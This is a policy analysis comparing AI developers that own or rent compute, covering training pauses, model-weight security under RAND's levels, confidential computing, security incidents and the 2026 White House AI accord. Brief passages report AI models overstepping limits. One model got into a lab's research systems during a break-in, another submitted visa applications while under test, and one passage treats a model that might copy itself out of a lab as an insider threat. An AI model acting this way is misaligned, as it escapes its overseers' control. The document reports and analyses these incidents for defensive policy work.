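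| Share re-let to rivals (s) | Rivals' compute afterwards | Rivals' gain | All frontier compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 12.5 percent | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 percent | 100 |

If rivals get all the computing power that a developer gives up when it pauses, the total doesn't fall, and the pause only changes who does the training. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI together used about 4.94 million. If Anthropic had given up all of this computing power and those four had taken it over, theirs would have grown by 24 percent.

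Whether such a pause is still worthwhile depends on how careful the rivals are. Suppose each unit of compute creates a risk of a at the pausing lab and b at its rivals. If the pause frees C units and the rivals receive a share s of them, it removes a risk of aC and adds one of bsC, so it reduces total risk only if s is less than a ÷ b. If the rivals are equally careful, the pause reduces risk as long as they receive less than all of the freed compute. If they are twice as dangerous, it increases risk once they receive more than half.

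Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise amounts to a belief that b is larger than a, but the formula leaves out some effects that favor pausing. When a leading developer pauses, it stops showing its rivals what is possible, so they may advance more slowly even with more chips. Some of the freed hardware would also go to customers who use it for work unrelated to frontier AI, such as weather forecasting or filmmaking.

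On June 1, 2026, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its business does not substantially depend on its contracts with Anthropic, which it would otherwise have to file. SpaceX wrote that, because of the computing shortage, the capacity Anthropic uses "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could be used for SpaceX's own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Renting the GPUs to a new tenant or using them for SpaceX's own models could help a rival. A tenant able to rent several hundred thousand GPUs would probably be another AI developer, and SpaceX's models compete directly with Claude. SpaceX had an interest in making the change sound easy, because otherwise it might have had to publish the contracts. But its answer is believable, because Google was also renting from SpaceX and wanted to rent more.

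### Does owning the chips solve this?

An integrated firm can stop training without giving up its chips to anyone else. Google could leave its TPUs idle or use them to answer questions in Search, and it would still have them if it restarted training. This looks like an important advantage over a lab that rents its chips.

However, a company that rents chips also controls them for as long as it keeps paying. Anthropic could stop a training run on Amazon's hardware and use the machines to serve customers or study safety, as OpenAI did with some of its capacity in August. The minimum payments in Anthropic's long-term contracts make a pause expensive, but they also reduce leakage, because Anthropic would save little by giving the capacity back.

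The SpaceX leases are different because Anthropic will be able to end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Keeping that capacity through a six-month pause would cost about $18.6 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic could afford it, but its shareholders might ask why it was paying that much for machines it had promised not to train on. SpaceX could also give notice, and Anthropic could then no longer pay to keep the hardware from a rival.

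| What the pausing company does | Who uses the chips | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Owns them and leaves them idle | Nobody | Income the chips could have earned |
| Owns them and moves them to its products | The same company | Slower progress on new models |
| Owns them and rents them out | Cloud customers, perhaps rivals | Slower progress, partly offset by rent |
| Rents them and keeps paying | The same company, or nobody | The full rent |
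| Rents them and ends the lease | The owner or its next tenant | Loss of capacity it may need later |

A pause by a company that owns its computing can also cause leakage. Google sells a great deal of computing to Anthropic, which wants more. If Google paused Gemini's training, its cloud division could earn money by letting Anthropic, a rival, train on the spare TPUs. Google could refuse, but it would then give up that income as well as its lead. Ownership does let Google make this choice without a cloud provider's consent and keep making it for as long as it likes.

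Outsiders may find a pause harder to verify when the developer owns its data centers. Amazon could probably tell if Anthropic stopped training on Amazon's machines, but no outside cloud provider could tell if Google stopped training Gemini, because Google trains it in its own data centers. Rivals that doubt a pause is real have less reason to join it.

A partial pause is hard to see under either arrangement. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on certain models while smaller runs continued. The public learned of this because OpenAI announced it, and a cloud provider might not have noticed any difference.

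People inside the company could check such a claim under either arrangement. In November OpenAI began admitting assessors from four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. To confirm a pause at Google, evaluators would need to monitor how the company divides its TPUs among Gemini, Search and cloud customers for as long as the pause lasted.

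## Keeping model weights secure on owned and rented hardware

A company that pauses training still has trained models that could be stolen. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. An integrated firm keeps most of its weights in its own buildings, while a lab that rents hardware has to store its weights in other companies' data centers.

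### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND defined five levels of protection, each including the measures of the levels below it. RAND defined the levels after interviewing experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimated which attackers could carry them out.

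| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | What it means for rented hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, multifactor login | A standard cloud service is enough |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centers; outside tests | A standard cloud's guards are enough |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies; software that stops even authorized staff from copying the weights | No machines shared with other customers |
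| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data | At least a separate room; probably more than a standard cloud offers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; nobody works on it alone | Only thoroughly vetted suppliers |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defense at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

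The limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. A frontier model can take up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second network link could transmit in 80 seconds. RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves level 4 hardware to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so copying everything would take 20 years. A thief could shorten this to five years by compressing the model from 16 bits per weight to 4. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is much smaller than the file.

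The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but differed sharply over levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company could limit outgoing data without hampering legitimate work.

### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what companies would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The main concern is a model that can do AI research by itself, which a lab might use internally long before selling it.

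Under the draft, a lab keeps its weights in "weight enclaves," isolated groups of machines that run only approved code. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. To move more than a small amount of data out of an enclave, someone has to carry it on an encrypted disk. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the machines constantly exchange data during training. A lab with several hosts would also need at least one enclave at every host that runs the model.

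RAND now thinks companies could build one kind of level 5 facility with existing technology. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and one-way data links. They would suit national security or emergency services better than a public chatbot. RAND calls the design "vertically integrated," meaning that engineers plan everything together, from the overall concept to the circuits. A lab could still rent such a building from someone else.

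In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) also preferred a custom design and found that adding controls to a general-purpose system had "limited upside." Public standards are at an early stage. In July, NIST, the US standards agency, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft threat analysis with basic recommendations.

Even a perfect enclave would leave research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation, and owning the data center does little to prevent that. If better algorithms account for most recent progress, as Kaplan wrote, a rival might gain more from such a conversation than from an old model's weights.

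### What the developers say they meet

Most developers describe their security in their own terms. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers," according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*. The standard is close to RAND's level 3, but it left out sophisticated insiders, while RAND's level covers insider threats. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put the standard in place. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has recommended security from about level 2 to level 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are, but these recommendations don't show what level Google has reached.

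By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and all relied on security to keep extremists from stealing the models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* doubted that the companies had backed up their claims. According to *Security*, a talk from May 2025, researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's security levels forbid from level 2 upward.

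The most specific public rating comes from a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the same report as placing both below that level. Either way, the two labs can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined government. Both rent most of their hardware, so the ratings can't show whether Google is more secure because it owns its hardware.

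### Who can reach the weights

The table shows how many companies could affect the security of Gemini on Google's own TPUs and of Claude on the hardware Anthropic rents from its four largest hosts.

| Kind of access | Gemini on Google's TPUs | Claude on rented hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to the machines | 1: Google | 4: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Administrator access | 1: Google | Up to 5: Anthropic and the four hosts |
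| Influence over chip design | 2: Google, Broadcom | 5: Google, Broadcom, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD |
| Making the chips | 1: TSMC | 1: TSMC |
| Different companies in total | 3 | 9 |

These totals are minimums because they leave out smaller hosts, maintenance contractors, software suppliers, and the makers of memory and network equipment. If Google ran Gemini on the Nvidia chips it rents from SpaceX, its total would rise to five. Hosts vary in how much administrator access they have. On a machine the lab manages itself, the host's staff may have no login, but they could still tamper with its hardware or boot software.

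A developer may need copies of the weights in five kinds of places:

- the cluster that trains the model, which also saves unfinished versions
- the systems where researchers study and adjust it
- the servers that run it for the company's own staff and agents
- the servers that answer customers
- the sites of customers who run it themselves

Google can keep the first four in its own buildings. Its agreement to supply Gemini for classified military networks probably puts copies in the fifth. Anthropic depends on its hosts for most of these places, but it could train a model at one host and send it to the others only when the model is ready for customers. An unreleased model, which a thief would most want, would then be in far fewer places than the Claude that customers use.

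Using more hosts protects Anthropic against an interruption but makes its model weights harder to keep secret, because a thief needs only one copy. If each of four hosts independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19 percent.

Using several suppliers can also improve secrecy if an attacker has to defeat the equipment from all of them. Thiergart and colleagues propose protecting the links between sites with two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker. If an attacker had an independent 5 percent chance of defeating each device, the chance of defeating both would be 0.25 percent.

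### Advantages of owning everything

Google can have one security team set the rules for the chips, buildings and software that Gemini uses. When the team finds a weakness, it can change all of them without renegotiating a lease. Anthropic has to agree on protections with each company that hosts its models and check that the company provides them. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to adequately protecting their models and the physical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A developer that rents hardware can meet part of that commitment only through its contracts.

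Custom hardware matters more at the higher levels. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can refuse access requests from the computers controlling them, encrypt the data they exchange and resist tampering. Designers have to include these features before a chip goes to the factory, and developing them takes years. Google can order them for its next TPU. Anthropic has to persuade Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD to add them, though it spends enough on chips that they have reason to consider its requests.

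RAND's security level 5 allows hardware that a company develops itself or buys from suppliers that a very reliable source has vetted. Google comes closer to developing its own hardware than any other frontier developer, though it still depends on Broadcom and TSMC.

RAND also recommends at level 4 that companies vet their investors, so that nobody can use their influence to weaken security. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and host its models. They would risk lawsuits and their cloud businesses if they copied Claude, so their management is unlikely to steal it. A foreign spy among their employees is a more realistic danger, and Anthropic has no say in whom they hire.

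### Advantages of outside hosts

When a lab rents hardware, its host can sometimes notice something the lab's managers miss or would prefer to ignore, such as a huge overnight data transfer. At Google, the people who would notice such a transfer have the same chief executive as the people responsible for it. RAND advises companies at level 4 to tell employees how to report suspicions to an outside body, such as the FBI, when a senior official may be involved. But a host provides little oversight unless its contract or the law requires it to look for theft, and it may be unable to distinguish stolen weights from ordinary encrypted traffic.

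A security failure at an integrated firm can also spread further. If the firm's products, research and chip design share a login system, an attacker who defeats that system may reach all of them. A single insider can also collect many kinds of secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's data centers, its AI chips and the software that runs them, which Ding had copied in 2022 and 2023. At a lab that rents its hardware, few employees would have access to all three kinds of secrets.

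Spreading the work among companies limits the damage from a breach only if each one holds something different. Every host that runs Claude needs a copy of its weights, at least in encrypted form. Google hosts both Claude and its own Gemini, so a serious breach there could expose two companies' models at once.

The best argument for renting is that large platforms have more experience with security. RAND thought small and medium-sized organizations would be better off relying on large, trusted platforms, because a company that builds its own defenses may introduce new weaknesses. It expected level 3 security to require a team of at least two dozen people and level 4 a team of about 100, many of whom would be hard to hire.

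In the earlier example, a lab whose first data center had a 20 percent chance of a breach would be slightly worse off than one that used four good hosts. This matters for plans like Anthropic Direct, in which the lab takes over work that a cloud provider used to do. But even Google and Microsoft are among RAND's examples of organizations that had severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

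### How confidential computing narrows the difference

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the machine can copy them at that point. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's administrator can't read. In a version that meets RAND's conditions, it would work like this:

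1. The sealed area creates an encryption key that never leaves it.
2. The chip sends the lab a signed record of its identity and the software it has loaded.
3. If the lab approves the record, it encrypts the weights so that only this key can open them.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the model, and releases only the answers.

If this worked perfectly, Anthropic's hosts would still have the machines but could not read the weights. The number of companies in the table with administrator access to Claude would fall from as many as five to one. A company that owns its hardware can use the same method to guard against its own insiders, so that a Google administrator, for example, could not read Gemini's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how the method can protect customers' data as well as the model.

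The lab still has to trust the chip's designer, whose hardware signs the record. Nvidia designed the chips in SpaceX's machines, so a dishonest host would have to defeat another company's protections. With Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, the host is also the designer. Confidential computing therefore separates the host's role from the designer's best when the host bought the hardware from another company.

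Current products also have gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the main processor beside them. Makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand, and the host is best placed to carry one out. Nvidia's newer Rubin systems extend encryption to a whole rack of chips. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18 percent of organizations used some form of confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were running pilots, but the survey covered organizations in general, which rarely have to protect a frontier model from a state.

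Better sealing would also make it harder for a cloud provider to inspect a model on a regulator's behalf.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

None of the best-known recent incidents at the labs began with a host's machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Gaining access to a model is less serious than having its weights, because Anthropic can cut off a user. The contractor's access would have been just as dangerous if Anthropic had owned all the hardware it used.

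*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it had access. Harjas argues that if a startup can do this, a government could steal an automated AI researcher and erase the American lead. The break-in is good evidence of weak protection for code, but weaker evidence about weights, which a lab may guard separately.

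The same month, OpenAI's models got into parts of its research systems during the break-in that led to the August pause. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider. They expect many of the defenses against foreign states to also help against such a model, regardless of who owns the building.

Attackers can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. In September, three US agencies warned that six Chinese companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). Two of these models come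 from labs that rent most of their hardware and two from integrated firms, so owning the hardware offered no obvious protection against copying through the models' answers.

The clearest public cases of leaked weights date from 2023 and early 2024. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in early 2024 through an employee of a customer. Both leaks followed a decision to give outsiders a copy, although Meta owned its data centers and Mistral was a young lab without such a network.

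These few cases can't show whether owned or rented hardware is safer. Security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public and that many intruders go undetected for years. The companies also have good reason to keep their security reviews private, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Outside evaluators could compare the companies' defenses and publish only a security level for each, but they would need access to the hosts' data centers as well as the labs' systems.

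## The September 2026 White House accord and the political power of large technology firms

Outside evaluators can compare the labs' defenses only if the labs give them access or a government requires the labs to do so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to hire outside auditors. Three of the six are integrated firms and two are specialized labs, so the accord is a chance to see whether owning more of the industry gets a company better terms from a government.

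### What the six companies signed

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for SpaceX and its xAI unit, and President Greg Brockman for OpenAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but that their companies did not sign. The accord therefore leaves out two of the largest cloud providers, both of which also develop models.

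*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four steps. Each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test their alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, and an external auditor should check that they work. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure problems get fixed.

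The companies were already doing some of this, and they had made promises to a president before. Fifteen companies gave President Biden voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later, according to the White House (2024). Google promised that year to publish safety reports, but it later released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before the model card.

The accord sets no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But on the day of the signing, opponents blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory.

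The signers and their allies disagreed about how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety, as if the job were done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

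The board committees will probably be weaker at the integrated firms than at the labs. Founders control most of the votes at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, where Zuckerberg has about 61 percent, so at the next election they can vote out directors who displease them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit choose most of the directors at those two labs. Neither arrangement guarantees a strict committee, but directors chosen this way would have less to fear from the chief executive.

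### A task force and some deadlines

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

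The task force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic, in which a model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to fix problems. At its first official meeting on October 15, the task force gave itself 120 days, or until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, will build a system for labs to report breaches and hacks, but the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

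The accord received its first deadlines on December 3, after officials met with the six companies. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timeline for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on boards is even looser, since the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

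As of early December, the accord had produced a schedule but no completed audits. Outside assessors were already working at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic had committed to outside assessment before the accord.

### What each company had asked for

The companies disagreed about audits, state law and who should be able to block a release. The table is based on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues.

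| Company | Before a release | Outside audits | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Assessors assigned at random | States keep their laws unless Congress passes one at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | The existing federal center would test models; no position on blocking them | Every state law should require them | State laws lead to a national standard |
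| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, by established audit firms | No explicit position on overriding state laws |
| Meta | No review; the government gets partly trained models and technical staff | Not mentioned | Cooperation between labs and the federal government |

Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass. The accord has each company hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Anthropic's random assignment addresses this weakness. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

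Google and Meta got what they wanted on the most important question, whether anyone outside a company can stop a release, and Anthropic did not. The accord does include outside audits, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported and Zuckerberg's policy essay had left out. The accord's four steps do not include the stronger federal testing center that OpenAI requested.

### Zuckerberg's draft and Trump's own views

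Meta had an unusual advantage because Zuckerberg came up with the accord. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win over the other guests. Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text. Writing the first draft let Zuckerberg decide what the others had to argue against, and Amodei would have had to refuse to sign in front of the president to get anything much stronger.

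But Trump may not have needed persuading. In May he was due to sign an executive order asking companies to give the government 90 days with their most capable models before release. He cancelled the event, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary. Politico described the change as a victory for the AI industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A consultant cited by PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributed the delay to pushback from the industry and from Sacks.

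The administration was also divided into three camps, according to anonymous White House sources cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks wanted few restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter ones on models such as Claude Mythos. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored a voluntary first look at new models, which is roughly what the June order provides. The order could as easily be a compromise among officials as a concession to companies.

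There is also no evidence that integrated firms led the resistance. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the top AI companies in general were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid harsher steps. The accord is one agreement with a president who already disliked regulation, so it is weak evidence that any particular kind of company has bargaining power.

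### Investment and government contracts

Large companies can offer politicians job creation and construction. At the September lunch, Trump praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth" and said they had agreed to support schools or lower energy costs near their data centers. He also suggested that the data centers would go overseas if local opposition continued.

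Specialized labs can make this kind of offer too. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate plan ten months before Meta said in 2025 that it would invest $600 billion in the United States by 2028. But Meta can pay for much of its plan out of advertising revenue, while OpenAI depends on its partners and lenders to meet their commitments.

Data centers have also become unpopular enough to hurt the politicians who support them, so a promise to build more is less useful to a governor whose voters want them stopped. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

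The government's dependence on conglomerates is better evidence of their power. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Its 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for frontier AI were worth up to $200 million each. An agency can switch chatbots fairly quickly, but moving its records and software to a new cloud can take years.

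The Trump administration's quarrels with Musk and Anthropic show how the government's dependence on a company can protect it. When Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to end the contracts of Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Anthropic had no such protection in early 2026, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX was hard to replace for its rockets and satellites, and it had not yet bought xAI. Now that it has, the government would have to deal with the company that launches its satellites if it wanted to punish xAI.

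The companies also help the government in smaller ways. On the morning of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot for government services. The program for the launch listed Google, SpaceX, Meta and the investment firm 8VC as the four sponsors.

### Lobbying and election money

In quarterly filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. In 2025, Meta's total rose to about $26 million, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rose to about $3 million each. Meta also lobbies on many issues besides AI, including children's safety and privacy, so the gap on AI alone is smaller.

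The labs are also spending heavily on lobbying relative to their revenue. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $23 on lobbying for every $100,000 of its roughly $13 billion in revenue, compared with about $13 for every $100,000 of Meta's roughly $201 billion.

Election money follows a less regular pattern, since much of it comes from individuals. The largest sums go to super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

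| Donor | Kind of company | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Integrated firm | More than $250 million for the 2024 election | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans |
| Meta | Integrated firm | About $65 million by early 2026 | Its own committees, which back state candidates friendly to AI |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Specialized lab | $25 million in 2025 | MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump |
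| Anthropic | Specialized lab | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules |

The figures for Musk and the Brockmans come from Federal Election Commission filings. The New York Times reported Meta's figure, and Anthropic announced its own gift. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules on AI.

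This money bought access more reliably than results. Musk was the biggest donor of 2024, but within months of the inauguration he was fighting with the president over a budget bill. The specialized labs don't act as a bloc in elections either, since Brockman and Anthropic funded opposing campaigns on AI rules.

### Media platforms and pressure on Europe

Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's managers decide what billions of people see on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable platform, although ChatGPT's answers to political questions may come to have similar influence. Platform owners can promote their own arguments, as Musk often does on X, and politicians who depend on a platform to reach voters may be reluctant to offend its owner.

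Owning a platform also exposes a company to pressure from a hostile president. Meta, X and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and Trump sued all three. Legal scholars generally considered the suits weak, but in 2025 Meta settled for $25 million, YouTube for $24.5 million and X for about $10 million.

American trade policy has helped the large companies abroad. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. In December, after the European Commission fined X, the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws.

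The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems the following year. It is hard to know how much American pressure contributed, because the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI lab Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay. The Commission kept enforcing its other laws, and fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology less than two weeks after Trump's tariff threat. Any relief from the AI Act would help OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google.

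### Where the large companies lost

Integrated firms do not reliably get the policies they lobby for. The Financial Times reported that in the summer of 2025, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the idea, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. California passed SB 53, a frontier AI law, that September with Anthropic's endorsement, and New York enacted its own in December.

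Trump then tried to do by executive order part of what Congress had refused to do. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describes a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state laws that the president considered "onerous." The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and write rules that could cost those states broadband money. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that this work was late. Illinois still enacted a frontier AI law in July.

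State legislators answer to local voters, many of whom distrust AI companies, and they don't have to manage a rivalry with China. They also hear from more than one side of the industry. When one company supports a rule, it is harder for the others to claim the rule is impossible to follow. Making that claim harder may be the most useful thing Anthropic did for SB 53.

Size has also been a disadvantage in antitrust law. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized online search and parts of the advertising technology market. The Justice Department filed the search case during Trump's first term and continued to seek a forced sale of the Chrome browser during his second. Google kept Chrome, partly because the judge thought chatbots such as ChatGPT had brought new competition to search. Meta won its own antitrust case in November 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic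 has faced a government antitrust lawsuit.

### The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic

The two leading specialized labs face a federal investigation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed both as part of an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

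This could be a sign that specialized labs lack the political protection that companies like Google or Meta have. Anthropic has been in open conflict with the administration for most of the year, and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's movement. Ferguson, who leads the FTC, also helps run the task force that oversees the accord, so the companies negotiating with the task force know that one of its leaders can investigate them.

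However, political revenge is a poor explanation for the subpoena to OpenAI, whose president is one of Trump's largest donors. The two labs had also disclosed the summer's best-known incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, so an agency concerned with AI safety would naturally start with them. Other companies had incidents too, which makes the choice of only two harder to explain, but the FTC has said that people at other AI companies also received demands for testimony.

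The agency does not appear to have spared integrated firms in the past. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The seven included Alphabet, Meta and xAI, as well as OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The FTC may also come closest to enforcing the accord. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken public promise, such as a privacy policy that a company ignores, as deception. A signer that announced an outside audit and never held one might face such a case. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and Ferguson would have to be willing to bring the case against a company the president had just praised.

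### Do safety rules protect large companies?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt startups. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

The argument depends on fixed costs. If testing, reports and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, Alphabet would spend about 0.005 percent of its revenue of more than $400 billion on them. A developer with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent, which might stop it from training frontier models. An integrated firm also already has lawyers and compliance staff, and can spread their cost over many products.

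State laws address much of this by placing their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the same $20 million would be about 4 percent of revenue. Chips are a far bigger obstacle to a newcomer. Anthropic spent about 500 times that amount on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

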